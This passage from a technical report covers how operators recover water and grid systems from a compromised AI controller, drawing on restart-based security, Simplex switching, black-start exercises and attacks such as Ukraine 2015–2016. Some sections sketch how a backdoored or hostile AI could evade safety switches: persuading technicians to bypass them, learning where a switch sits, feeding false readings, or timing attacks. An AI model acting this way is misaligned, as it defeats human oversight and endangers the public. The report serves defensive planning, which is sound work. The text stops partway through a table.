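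Restarting on a fixed schedule, without the calculation, gives no such guarantee. If an attacker has probability p of causing damage between one restart and the next, the chance of damage over k intervals is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1%, that reaches 50% after 69 intervals. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that fixed restarts helped most when attacks took a long time to develop. When much of the danger came soon after each restart, fixed restarts could make damage more likely, because they repeatedly gave the attacker another chance during that period.

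The calculation gets harder when an attacker can compromise several controllers at once. Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed that the system stays safe if the most that each controller can use of the safety margin adds up to no more than the whole margin. The most a controller can use is the fastest rate at which it can use up the margin, multiplied by the time needed to recover it. If a second AI controls another inlet to the tank, can raise the level by 0.01 m a minute, and takes 40 minutes to recover, it could use 0.4 m of the 1.0 m margin, leaving 0.6 m for the first controller. The first controller could use that 0.6 m in 30 minutes. The restart and the backup need 15 of those minutes, so the longest interval between restarts falls from 35 minutes to 15.

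### What a restart removes

Abdi and colleagues assume that the read-only software was clean to begin with. That assumption fails if an AI model has a backdoor or aims of its own, and every restart loads the same weights. A restart still clears instructions planted in the agent's memory, unless that memory is stored somewhere that survives the restart.

The physical guarantee can still hold, because the safety window already allows for the worst command at every moment, whether it comes from an intruder or from the model itself. But the AI must not start until the timer is set, and the software that runs before then has to be sound. A restart under these conditions protects the tank but does not make the AI more trustworthy.

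The storage also has to be read-only. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (*Work-in-Progress*, 2021) observed that earlier restart designs could not stop an attacker from altering the stored software to make the attack survive a reboot, and they proposed adding secure boot. Even a clean reload may leave traces of the attack elsewhere in the machine. In simulations for *REPOSE* (2026), a restart returned a system under attack to safety, but its output still drifted slightly because the attack had polluted the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. Also cleaning the cache removed the drift.

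### An agent that decides when to reboot

Restarting on a timer interrupts the plant even when nothing is wrong. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to restart equipment only when an intrusion seems likely. They built a software replica of an industrial network with three supervisory computers and two water tanks, and attacked it over 14 days of running time. Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network traffic. It can then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its passwords and network address, which may briefly interrupt operation.

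Le and Stadler set a penalty of 10 points for each period a tank process is corrupted and 3 points for resetting it, so a simple rule that compares the two would reset the tank once the probability of corruption passed 30%. The best trained agent did better than a rule of this kind, and nearly as well as one that could see exactly what the attacker had done. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent estimates the attacker's progress with a model that includes the attacker's behavior, so it starts with information that a real defender may not have.

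Le and Stadler didn't test other networks or kinds of attack, and they left operational safety for future work, which is the more serious gap for an operator. An agent that counts network packets might reboot a pump controller when the tank is at 3.8 m, and the tank could overflow during a 10-minute restart. The two approaches could be combined, with the agent choosing when to restart and the physical calculation setting the latest time and ruling out restarts from a dangerous state. The recovery plan would also have to cover the agent, since it would itself be an AI controller that can interrupt a live process without approval.

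### Returning control to the AI

In the original Simplex design, the main controller stayed off after a switch to the backup until someone re-enabled it by hand. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex automatically returns control to its main controller, which is a learned one, using either of two rules. The first simulates the learned controller for a set number of steps and returns control if it would not trigger another switch in that time. The second returns control once the process is far enough from the switching boundary.

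The rover uses the second rule. It can switch to the backup at 0.41 m from an obstacle, but it returns control to the learned controller only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. Without the gap between these distances, control could pass back and forth every fraction of a second. For the tank, an operator might return control at 3.5 m, which guarantees at least 10 minutes before the level can reach 3.7 m again.

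Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the backup is in charge. The learned controller keeps proposing commands, which the system does not carry out, and the training penalises those that would have triggered the switch. Phan and colleagues tested the rover from 1,000 starting points before and after about 71,000 training updates. The number of runs that would have triggered the switch fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. In a simulated artificial pancreas, a deliberately undertrained controller produced unrecoverable insulin doses in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

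These results are good for a controller that makes honest mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence about an adversarial one. Simulating a backdoored model won't reveal the backdoor unless the simulation contains the trigger, and training a model to avoid the switch may only teach it where the switch is. The second rule doesn't examine the controller at all. A level of 3.5 m means the tank can tolerate ten minutes of bad commands, but it gives no reason to expect good ones afterward.

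Returning control to the AI too early won't cause an overflow as long as the switch still works and keeps checking every command. But the AI may have other powers that the switch doesn't cover. After a suspected compromise, Sha's older arrangement is better, and a person should decide when the AI returns to service.

### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

These proofs depend on accurate sensors. If an attacker makes the level gauge read 0.2 m low, a switch set for 3.7 m will act at 3.9 m and the water could reach 4.2 m. Abdi and colleagues allow an attacker to falsify readings inside the computer but assume that the sensors themselves are correct. Badr and Al Maruf consider only attacks on the commands and leave attacks on sensors for later work. A waterworks can largely meet this condition with a separate float that has its own wire to the pump.

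The AI must not be able to control the switch, its power supply, its settings or any override. Sha required proof that faults in the complex software could not corrupt the simple part. A safety controller on its own circuit board fails that test if the AI holds the password for changing its limits. It also fails if the AI can persuade a technician that the switch is faulty and needs bypassing.

Engineers must know how the process behaves under the worst command. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that they have to design a new switching rule for each system. If a forgotten second pump increases the fastest possible rise from 0.02 to 0.03 m a minute, the switch at 3.7 m comes too late and the water could reach 4.15 m. Engineers should calculate the rate from the size of the pumps and pipes rather than from records of normal operation, because a hostile controller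 may choose a combination of commands that no operator has ever used. The proof also covers only the quantities in the model, so an AI could hold the level at 3.2 m while switching a pump on and off until the motor burned out.

Finally, the backup needs a safe state that it can reach and hold. Turning off the pumps prevents an overflow, but the town would eventually run out of water, so the backup must also start a pump when the level is low. It may have to do this for days while the team rebuilds the AI. Some processes have more limited safe states. The artificial pancreas can stop giving insulin, but it can't take back a dose. If the backup is a person, the five minutes in the tank example must be replaced by the time that person needs to notice the problem and take over, which is far harder to guarantee.

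Many machines come close to meeting all four conditions. Abdi and colleagues suggest using their method to control storage temperature, chemical processes and water pipe pressure. In each case, a few measurements describe most of the danger, and software cannot push pumps and heaters beyond their maximum output.

### Agents with open-ended access

An agent that can write software, spend money or send messages to people has no equivalent of the maximum pump rate. A bank transfer or a leaked customer file can do its full damage in seconds, so even a fast switch may come too late. There may also be nothing a backup can do, because no command can recall a stolen file. Restarting the agent's computer won't help if the agent has already copied itself to another one or paid somebody to act for it.

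The switch also cannot reliably identify dangerous commands. It can test whether a water level is above 3.7 m, but the same line of code may repair one system and sabotage another. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a check on changes that AI agents request to cloud computing systems, and compares it with the safety controllers used on physical machines. The check can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is safe is still probabilistic, so an adversary that can try many changes may eventually get a harmful one approved.

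Operators can recover part of the guarantee by adding limits and delays to systems that lack natural inertia. If a bank limits an agent to $10,000 a day and an auditor can freeze the account within three days, the agent can lose at most $30,000 from that account. A compulsory 30-day delay on deleting backups works similarly. These limits hold only if someone outside the agent's control enforces them, and each covers only some actions. The bank's limit, for example, doesn't stop the agent from signing a contract by email. Society-wide circuit breakers would face this difficulty on a much larger scale.

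## Exercises in restarting a power grid under cyberattack

The operator of a water tank can calculate a safe handover time from the water level and pump size, but after a blackout, the operators of a regional power grid may not know the state of thousands of pieces of equipment. US utilities and government agencies have rehearsed restarting a grid in that condition while hackers interfere, which is the closest thing to a field test of recovery from a hostile controller.

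### How a black start works

Large power stations need electricity to run the pumps, fans and controls that start them. Sobczak (2018), in *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*, quotes an engineer's rule of thumb that any generator above 30 or 40 megawatts (MW) needs a smaller one to start it. A restoration therefore begins with a small generator that can start by itself, usually a diesel or gas unit. It sends power to a larger plant along a cranking path, a route of lines and substations that operators have isolated from the rest of the dead grid.

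Operators then connect customers one block at a time. This creates an island, a small separate grid in which generation matches demand. They build several islands and finally synchronise them, matching voltage and timing closely enough to join them.

Islands are fragile because they have so little spinning machinery to absorb a mistake. If demand exceeds generation by ΔP, the frequency f initially falls at the rate

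60 × ΔP / (2HS) hertz per second,

where 60 is the normal frequency in North America, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply that capacity. Take an island with S = 50 MW and H = 4 seconds. Connecting a 5 MW neighbourhood makes the frequency fall by 0.75 hertz per second until the generator adds power. On a grid 10,000 times larger, the same neighbourhood would have no noticeable effect.

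Suppose the operator's screen shows 5 MW but the neighbourhood draws 10 MW, perhaps because every heater and refrigerator starts at once after a long outage. The frequency falls by 1.5 hertz per second. If the generator takes two seconds to respond, the drop reaches 3 hertz, which may be enough for protective equipment to disconnect the generator. If it does, the island goes dark and the operators have to start again.

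Joining two islands leaves even less room for error. If both have voltage V but their cycles are out of step by an angle δ, the voltage across the open switch between them is 2V sin(δ/2). This is 17% of V at 10 degrees and 200% at 180 degrees, where closing the switch could cause a surge that damages generators. If the islands' frequencies differ by 0.1 hertz, the angle goes through a full cycle every ten seconds and is within 10 degrees of zero for only about half a second.

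| Step | What operators need to know | What a false reading can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Start the first generator | Its fuel supply and condition | Hours lost on a unit that cannot run |
| Energise the cranking path | Which breakers (heavy switches) are open, and the voltage at each substation | Power sent into damaged equipment |
| Connect customers | Frequency, spare capacity and the size of each block of demand | An overload that blacks out the island |
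| Join two islands | Voltage, frequency and angle on both sides | A damaging surge |

A false reading can also do harm by leading people to do nothing. *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), an account by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives the example of a substation that appears on screen to have power when it doesn't. Nobody tries to restore it, so the whole area it feeds may stay without power.

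Accurate readings don't help if the first generator won't start. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards. Its *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) reports that more than 150 generating units designated for black starts, with about 19,000 MW of capacity, had outages during a winter storm in December 2022. Of these units, 119 ran on natural gas. Gas supply may itself depend on electricity, so a restart plan can contain a circular dependency like those that prevent computer services from restarting. NERC recommends that owners of units that can burn a second fuel regularly test starting them on it.

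### Restarting without control software

Most of the information in the table normally reaches the control room through SCADA, the software that reads and operates remote equipment. An energy management system (EMS) analyses those readings and helps balance generation and demand. For the review *Planning Restoration Absent SCADA or EMS*, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2017) and NERC asked eight utilities how they would restore power without either system.

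All eight utilities said they could still carry out their plans, though more slowly. Their black-start generators don't need the software. Crews would drive to substations, operate the switches by hand and report voltages by phone or radio, while power-station staff monitored the frequency. Control room staff would mark live lines on paper diagrams, in some companies with coloured pins. Most also had a spreadsheet for tracking each island's demand and spare capacity.

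The review also found several practical weaknesses. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but the utilities estimated that full restoration after a widespread blackout could take more than a day even with the software working. Most expected traffic to delay crews, and one had arranged helicopters. Another noted that fuel trucks might be parked behind garage doors that need electricity to open. The later stages would be the hardest, because operators rely more on the analysis software when joining large islands.

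The utilities said they might leave the islands separate if they couldn't tell whether a cyberattack was over, so that another attack would not black out the whole region. The same approach makes sense after an AI controller is compromised.

The utilities' confidence is weaker evidence than a successful restart. FERC selected companies it considered competent and relied on their documents and interviews. It found that most had never included the loss of SCADA in their restoration drills. FERC also assumed that SCADA had stopped working, not that it was giving false readings.

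Backup methods that work after a breakdown may be unsafe when the controller is hostile. Some utilities, for example, were considering typing the crews' readings into SCADA so that operators could keep using their normal displays. A hostile controller with access to SCADA could alter those readings too. A paper map is slower to use, but the controller can't change it.

Manual operation also occupies the staff needed for repairs. In *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), the North American Transmission Forum, an industry group, considered a total loss of control software across several regions for several days. It concluded that staff with trucks and telephones could not run the grid indefinitely, partly because restoring the system would require the same staff. A water works would have this problem if the engineer operating the pumps by hand were also the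 only person who could check the backups.

### Plum Island

Tim Yardley, a University of Illinois researcher, told a US Senate committee in 2018 that utilities could manage the logistics of a traditional black start. He feared they were still unprepared for an attack that left them unable to trust the systems used to restore the grid (Landis+Gyr, 2018). Yardley led the construction of the test grid for a DARPA programme on this problem, Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems (RADICS). DARPA announced $77 million in funding in 2015 and ended the programme in 2020. Its researchers had to assume that attackers had already compromised the utilities' networks and field equipment.

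DARPA held seven exercises, at first in laboratories and then on Plum Island, a government-owned island near Long Island, New York. Engineers there built an isolated grid with live 13.2-kilovolt lines. More than 100 people took part in the fourth exercise, from 1 to 7 November 2018, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid*. In the scenario, a cyberattack had cut power across the region for a month and the backup batteries were drained. Grid operators from real companies ran two fictional utilities, using experimental tools supplied by researchers. A red team playing the attackers tried to undo the operators' work.

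The operators also had orders to keep one derelict building powered, whatever else happened. The organisers put fan-driven inflatable figures on its roof, the kind that car dealers use, so everyone could see whether the power was on. The figures showed this reliably because they were not connected to the control software.

Utility B assumed that its computers could not be trusted and first restored power by sending workers to flip the switches by hand, Sobczak reported. Ukrainian utilities had done the same after a real attack in 2015. An engineer says in CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* that the grid had 40 or 50 breakers, some of which were compromised and communicated poorly. By the sixth day the teams were still struggling to stabilise the two utilities' grids. The organisers then planned to release a data-wiping program that would force the teams to rebuild much of their network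 configuration.

An attack also knocked out Utility B. The operators had to route power to the building from the other utility, one substation at a time, and they succeeded by the end of the seventh day.

In one of the most serious delays, researchers spent an entire day, a seventh of the exercise, investigating an anomaly in the grid's operation that they mistook for an attack by the red team. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, called it "a giant false positive for a day" and said that researchers stuck on an island would get "pretty paranoid". Such mistakes could be more frequent with a hostile AI controller, since staff would have reason to suspect every odd reading and the controller could create odd readings on purpose.

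Some of the tools failed, and others gave operators information in an unhelpful form. Rain grounded a balloon designed to detect where power was flowing. Many tools worked but needed their developers to adjust them, which meant waiting an hour or two for the next ferry. Defense One reported that in a real blackout the wait for a scarce expert could be days.

DARPA made progress on that last problem. In the final exercise, held over five days in October 2020 with three fictional utilities, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard ran the tools themselves. DARPA says the tools proved able to catch threats on the grid, but gives no detection rates or restoration times. It also describes a gap in eradication, because responders had no good way to connect to an infected grid device, find out what it was doing and fix it. One team was designing a port that would let authorised staff inspect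 a device's memory. Until these ports are common, replacing a suspect device may be safer than trying to clean it.

### Sensors that do not rely on the control system

Several RADICS teams built sensors to determine the actual state of the grid, regardless of what SCADA shows. Engineers on the island called this "ground truth". Some of the tools measured physical quantities directly instead of using the grid's digital signals.

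*Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (T&D World, 2020) describes GridState, a system developed by the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association. When a breaker receives a command, GridState reads the command from the network traffic and checks for voltage on the line beyond the breaker. It then alerts an operator, who asks whether anybody gave the command. If nobody did, a technician can go to the substation and set the breaker to local control, a setting in which most breakers ignore SCADA commands.

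According to the article, GridState gave teams the awareness they needed in every exercise so far. The author is NRECA's chief scientist and gives no error rates, so this is weak evidence about the product. The principle is still sound, because an attacker who controls only SCADA can change a breaker's displayed state but cannot put voltage on a dead line without operating real equipment.

Another team's sensor picked up the faint radio signals that a grid controller's electronics emit and compared them with the pattern from its normal software. At the first exercise, the equipment was too delicate for field conditions and its warnings were too uncertain to act on. By the last exercise, the sensor was contributing alerts. It worked from a distance and had no data connection through which malware could reach it.

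An independent sensor protects the operator only if it has its own wiring, power and display. Even then, it covers only what it measures. A voltage sensor can show that a line is live, but not that someone has altered a relay to disconnect the line at midnight.

Alarms also need to be accurate enough for a tired crew to act on. Suppose sensors check 50 breakers every hour and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Staff would get 12 false alarms a day. If they acted only when two independent sensors agreed, they would get about one every eight days, but they would also miss more attacks. If each sensor detects 90% of attacks, both will detect the same attack only 81% of the time. During a restoration, it may be reasonable to require two alarms before stopping work, but a single alarm should still be enough to send someone to look at the breaker.

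### Liberty Eclipse

The Department of Energy had helped run the 2018 exercise under the name Liberty Eclipse, and it took over the work when RADICS ended. It held its first full-scale exercise in 2022, according to *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026). The test grid has live power but no connection to the national grid. The department's *Liberty Eclipse* page describes a "no-fault" setting in which the attackers and defenders discuss the attacks as they happen.

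The 2025 exercise ran for five days. The Department of Energy's *Powering Resilience* (2025) reports six attack scenarios and more than 250 participants from over 20 organisations, while Huffman put attendance on the island at more than 300. Three teams defended the grid against attackers who ranged from noisy amateurs to skilled intruders trying to cause specific physical effects. They faced power fluctuations, ransomware and attacks that misused legitimate software already on the network. The last type most resembles an attack through a compromised AI controller, which could misuse its authority without installing anything new.

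Neither account reports how quickly the teams restored power or how many attacks they missed. NRECA's *Liberty Eclipse Offers Out-of-the-Box Cybersecurity Training for Co-ops This Fall* (2026) includes a more useful finding from a participant, Kaber Esplin, IT manager at a Utah electricity cooperative. Esplin worked on a grid of about a dozen substations where the attacks changed twice a day and the organisers deliberately degraded communications. The security staff saw an alert, but the people operating the grid "didn't know what it meant for the grid", so the alert led to no response even though the software had worked. A plant with an AI controller could prepare by writing down, for each type of alert, which physical equipment is at risk and who may disconnect the AI.

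### GridEx and the need to talk

People restoring power by hand need to be able to reach each other. The North American Transmission Forum surveyed companies on what they would need most after losing their control software. The companies ranked voice communication with outside organisations first and internal voice communication second, ahead of any means of monitoring or controlling the grid.

GridEx, which NERC runs every two years, tests coordination on a much larger scale than Plum Island. Companies respond to a shared scenario from their own sites, and executives separately discuss the decisions they would face. Crews restoring power rely on telephone networks that themselves need electricity. Participants in the 2021 exercise agreed that losing communications would "essentially halt the grid restoration process", Utility Dive reported.

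The utilities in FERC's review had anticipated part of this problem. All had satellite or other wireless systems, but they worried that satellite capacity would run short in an emergency because everyone would use it at once. Most preferred to own their backup equipment. An operator with an AI controller should also check whether the controller can reach the phone system or the staff contact list, since many office phones now share a network with the computers.

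More than 370 organisations joined GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, up from about 250 in 2023 (Graham, *GridEx VIII*, 2025). NERC released its lessons-learned report in March 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. One recommendation that bears directly on recovery is for the regional grid coordinators and the council of industry leaders to communicate better, so that they can keep working together in a large emergency, according to ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*. This problem has evidently persisted through several rounds of exercises. The Department of Energy's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026) describes a drill in September 2026, based partly on lessons from GridEx, in which organisations tried to contact a partner through their emergency systems. A water utility could run the same drill with a few radios and an hour of staff time.

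### How much weight the exercises can bear

Exercises, even routine drills, often reveal dependencies that nobody wrote down, such as the ferry timetable on Plum Island. *2026 Spring Restoration Drill* (2026), from PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, reports that alternative cranking paths helped, a few companies had trouble with their simulators, and some restoration plans needed minor updates.

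These exercises are much worse for measuring the chance of success. Weiss's red team made its attacks harder whenever the defenders did well, and it had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day event. The operators were therefore almost certain to succeed narrowly, whatever their skill. Even at a fixed difficulty, seven successes in seven exercises would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 65%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time (0.65^7).

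The participants also knew an attack was coming, which probably made them too suspicious, as the lost day suggests. Staff at a real plant are more likely to trust a false screen for too long. Unannounced tests would help correct for this. The official inquiry into the 2022 winter storm, citing practice in Texas, called for a study of whether unscheduled or unannounced tests of black-start generators would improve reliability. An operator could test its monitoring the same way by having a supervisor change one displayed reading on a safe, isolated part of the plant and timing how long staff take to notice.

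The exercises are also limited by their scale. A crew on Plum Island could visit every substation in a day, but DARPA notes that a computer model of a real grid may cover tens of thousands of points, and that engineers can spend weeks building one by hand. DARPA's researchers developed software that builds these models in minutes on an ordinary laptop, and an operator could keep that laptop disconnected until it was needed. Crews would still need time to travel between substations.

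The adversary was also human. The Department of Energy describes the Liberty Eclipse red team as a "human-based adversary", and the accounts of RADICS and GridEx mention no AI attacker. An AI that had been running the grid would start with valid credentials, detailed knowledge of the equipment and possibly a copy of the restoration plan, and it could act at every substation at once. An attacker as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra was in the UK government's tests could do a lot during a day lost to a false alarm.

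An isolated test grid would be a good place to practise recovering from a compromised AI controller. The organisers could give an AI red team the authority of a real controller, let it watch the defenders prepare, and leave its false readings on the screens after they disconnect it. They could then measure how long the operators take to build a stable island, and compare that with how long they take when the same software simply fails.

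## Case reports of operators who lost or distrusted their control systems

Ukrainian utilities have had to carry out the kind of recovery that the teams on Plum Island practised, but after real attacks. In December 2015 and December 2016, intruders used the operators' own control systems to cut the power, then tried to obstruct the repair. Two companies hit by destructive software and one huge blackout with no attacker provide further evidence about large rebuilds and real black starts.

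### Ukraine, 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other. The control software executed their commands as it would have executed an operator's, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Early accounts reported around 30 affected substations, but Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) puts the number above 50. A US government team interviewed company staff and concluded in CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that several people had operated the breakers remotely, probably with stolen credentials.

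The intruders also tried to hinder the repair. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, describes the steps they took. The intruders locked operators out of their workstations and wiped many machines with a program called KillDisk. They overwrote the firmware of the converters that pass commands from the control network to substation equipment, so even a rebuilt workstation couldn't have closed a breaker. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. An engineering paper from SEL, a maker of grid protection equipment, adds that they remotely turned off the backup power for the server room and the telephone system.

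None of this damaged the breakers or the lines, and the larger grid feeding the three companies stayed live. Behr and Sobczak reported in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. Staff disconnected infected workstations and servers from the grid, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Technicians drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

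One of the companies reported an outage of three hours, and most accounts say that all three had restored power within six, though a training document from Idaho National Laboratory gives less than four. The control systems took much longer to restore. Two months after the attack, CISA found all three companies still running under "constrained operations". Lee and Conway, who investigated the case, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the utilities went without automation for almost a year.

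Lee and Conway argue that people often misread the six hours as a success for cyber defence. They credit operators who, being used to lightning strikes and broken equipment, still knew how to run the grid by hand. The utilities had no comparable practice for an intruder who was using the control system against them.

The companies also had more than six months to find the intruders. Maschmeyer found in *The Subversive Trilemma* that all the affected companies had discovered the compromise months before the blackout and that none had acted on it. SANS and E-ISAC saw no sign that anyone was continuously monitoring the control network, and the remote connections into it apparently needed only a password.

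SANS and E-ISAC recommended securely storing known-good copies of control logic, project files and firmware, and working out in advance how many spare communication devices a restoration would need. They also proposed a "cyber blackstart", the ability to rebuild the essential computers from bare machines and stored base configurations. In 2016, CISA told operators to plan for safe operation or shutdown assuming that the control system is "actively working counter to" safety. Operators need almost exactly the same assumption when planning for a compromised AI controller.

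The main facts of this case are well supported. The US team could not examine the technical evidence, but the interviews were consistent with each other and with company documents, and SANS staff saw some of the forensic data separately. The claim about the lost year is based on the two investigators' recollection, and they don't explain which systems took longest or why.

### Ukraine, 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, malicious software opened the breakers at a single transmission substation north of Kyiv, cutting off about 200 megawatts of demand and leaving a fifth of the capital without power. The software, which researchers call Industroyer or CrashOverride, could run without a human operator. According to Lee and Conway, it could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes the year before.

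The grid operator, Ukrenergo, could no longer monitor or control the substation. A second component of the malware erased configuration files, including those that define how a substation's devices work together. Salazar, Castro and colleagues point out in *A Tale of Two Industroyers* that losing these files could make remote operation impossible even after the devices had power again. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), Ukrenergo's staff restored power by hand without fully knowing the substation's condition. Maschmeyer puts the outage at 75 minutes.

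The attack seemed to have taken a lot of work for a 75-minute blackout. In 2019, Joe Slowik, an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, proposed that the blackout was only the first step. His explanation centres on protective relays, which measure current and open a breaker when the current becomes dangerous. They have to act quickly because the heat produced in a conductor rises with the square of the current. A fault that carries ten times the normal current heats a line 100 times as fast, and a relay that responds in one second lets through ten times as much heat as one that responds in a tenth of a second.

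Dragos rebuilt the order of events from the utility's network logs, as Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, reported:

1. The malware opened every breaker in the substation.
2. It then disabled the station's computers, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment.
3. Last, it sent packets designed to put four Siemens protective relays into a dormant state, which would have lasted until someone restarted them by hand.

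Slowik believes the attackers expected engineers to rush to the substation and restore power without knowing that the relays were off. A surge or fault could then have wrecked a transformer or injured a worker, and the outage might have lasted for months. The best evidence for this is the order of the steps. A relay on a dead line has nothing to protect, so disabling it after the blackout makes sense only if the attackers were thinking about what would happen when the power returned.

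There are good reasons for doubt. The packets went to the wrong network addresses, probably because the attackers made a mistake, so the relays kept working and nobody saw what disabling them would have done. Slowik himself said that other safeguards might have prevented damage, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. Backup relays are one example. A disabled relay also causes harm only if something else goes wrong while it is off. Dragos did not name the government body that provided the logs, so it is hard for others to check the reconstruction.

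Outside opinion on Slowik's explanation is divided. Idaho National Laboratory considers it likely, but Haji, in *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal reference work on cyber operations, calls the real purpose unclear. A presentation by Vasyliv of Ukrenergo describes physical damage as the attackers' aim according to Dragos, without giving Ukrenergo's own view. Dragos was more cautious at first. In its 2017 report, *CRASHOVERRIDE*, it expected an attack of this kind to cause outages of hours or a few days. Salazar and colleagues ran the malware against simulated and real grid equipment. They conclude that without the attackers' configuration files, which investigators never recovered, nobody can know exactly which devices it targeted or what it told them to do. But they found that one component sent a breaker 36 rapid commands, alternately opening and closing it. They think this may have been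 meant to damage equipment, so the case for destructive intent doesn't depend on the relays alone.

The attackers may instead have had the more modest aim of slowing the crews down, since a dormant relay needs a visit and a manual restart. They had done the same in 2015 by corrupting the converters. Either aim would mean they had planned for the repair crews' response, and this is the clearest public case of an adversary doing so.

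Ukrenergo's speed may have protected it, since the crew might have restored power before the attackers expected, but it could as easily have led to serious damage. Suppose checking the relays at a substation takes half an hour, and energising it without protection could cause damage that takes 60 days, or 1,440 hours, to repair. The check is worth the delay if the chance of such damage is above 0.5/1,440, or about 1 in 2,900. That low threshold strongly favours checking a single substation. With 50 substations and ten crews, the checks would add two and a half hours to the blackout, so an operator might reasonably check the relays for lines to hospitals and waterworks first, and energise those lines before checking the rest.

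Someone has to check the relay in person, not from the control-room screen. Similarly, before a water utility crew restarts a pump by hand, it should test the pressure relief valve and the motor's overload cut-out, particularly if the AI controller could change their settings.

### Maersk, 2017

The shipping company Maersk lost most of its office network on 27 June 2017. A destructive program called NotPetya had entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and spread by itself. Ships kept sailing because their computers were unaffected, but gates closed at some of the company's port terminals and customers couldn't book online. Staff took orders through personal email accounts and WhatsApp.

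Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. During that time it handled about 80% of its usual volume, largely by hand. The company estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk's rebuild depended on its login directory, which records every user and what each may do. The company had about 150 copies, on servers called domain controllers that constantly updated one another. Staff could restore a failed server from any of the others, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once. NotPetya wiped every copy it could reach. Wired reported in 2018 that a single copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken its server offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to transfer the data, so employees flew it to England.

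Maersk was lucky, though perhaps less so than the story suggests. If each of 150 servers is offline 1% of the time, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one is offline at a given moment is 1 − 0.99^150, or 78%. That figure assumes the attack comes at a random time. An AI controller that can detect which servers are connected could wait until all of them are, reducing the chance to zero. Deliberately keeping one copy offline avoids this problem.

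Against a patient intruder, Maersk would also have had to check its only surviving directory for planted accounts before letting anyone log in.

### Norsk Hydro, 2019

Criminals encrypted computers at the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019 and demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. The attack affected about 22,000 computers at 170 sites. The company cut the connections between its plants, and staff used paper notices on the doors to tell colleagues not to connect their machines to the network.

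Furnaces and presses still worked, and the smelters kept running with more manual operation than usual. The division that presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames had the worst trouble, because its plants relied on the network for details of what to make and for whom. Workers went back to printed order lists and old paper instructions. Some retired employees returned to help because they remembered how to run production without computers.

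That division was working at about half its normal rate within days. A week after the attack, most of it had reached 70–80%, but the unit that makes building systems had almost stopped. Restoring the computers from backups took months, and the company postponed its first-quarter results by about five weeks.

Norsk Hydro could make metal without its network because people had kept paper order lists and still remembered how to do the work. A plant that has had an AI controller for ten years may have neither the lists nor the skill. It can print each day's schedule and machine settings every morning at almost no cost, but keeping up the skill to use them is harder.

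### The Iberian blackout, 2025

Almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. Central European Summer Time on 28 April 2025, after voltages rose out of control and power stations disconnected in a cascade. The grid companies had to carry out a black start. Investigators found no cyberattack, so the recovery did not involve a hostile controller.

Spain was able to draw power from France and Morocco, whose grids were still live. According to the timeline published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, the first line from France was energised at 12:44 p.m. and the link from Morocco at 1:04 p.m. Meanwhile, several Spanish hydroelectric stations started without outside power and began to build islands.

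Portugal borders only Spain, so it had no neighbouring grid with power. It depended on two power stations with black-start equipment, and both failed at their first attempts. They succeeded at 4:11 and 5:26 p.m., so Portugal had no island for more than three and a half hours after the collapse. A line from Spain came back at 6:36 p.m. The Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 12:22 a.m., nearly 12 hours after the collapse, and the Spanish one at about 4 a.m., after about 15 and a half hours.

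The Portuguese delay resembles the trouble with American black-start units in the winter storm of 2022. In both cases, designated starting generators failed when the grid needed them, without any action by an adversary. An operator that assumes its backup will start on the first attempt is therefore optimistic, even leaving sabotage aside.

### Restoring service and restoring trust

The recovery times make sense only if restoring service and restoring trust in the control system are treated separately. Service is restored when customers have power, water or deliveries again. Operators can trust the control system again once they have good evidence that it will carry out their commands and do nothing else.

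| Case | Service | Normal systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Within 6 hours | Almost a year |
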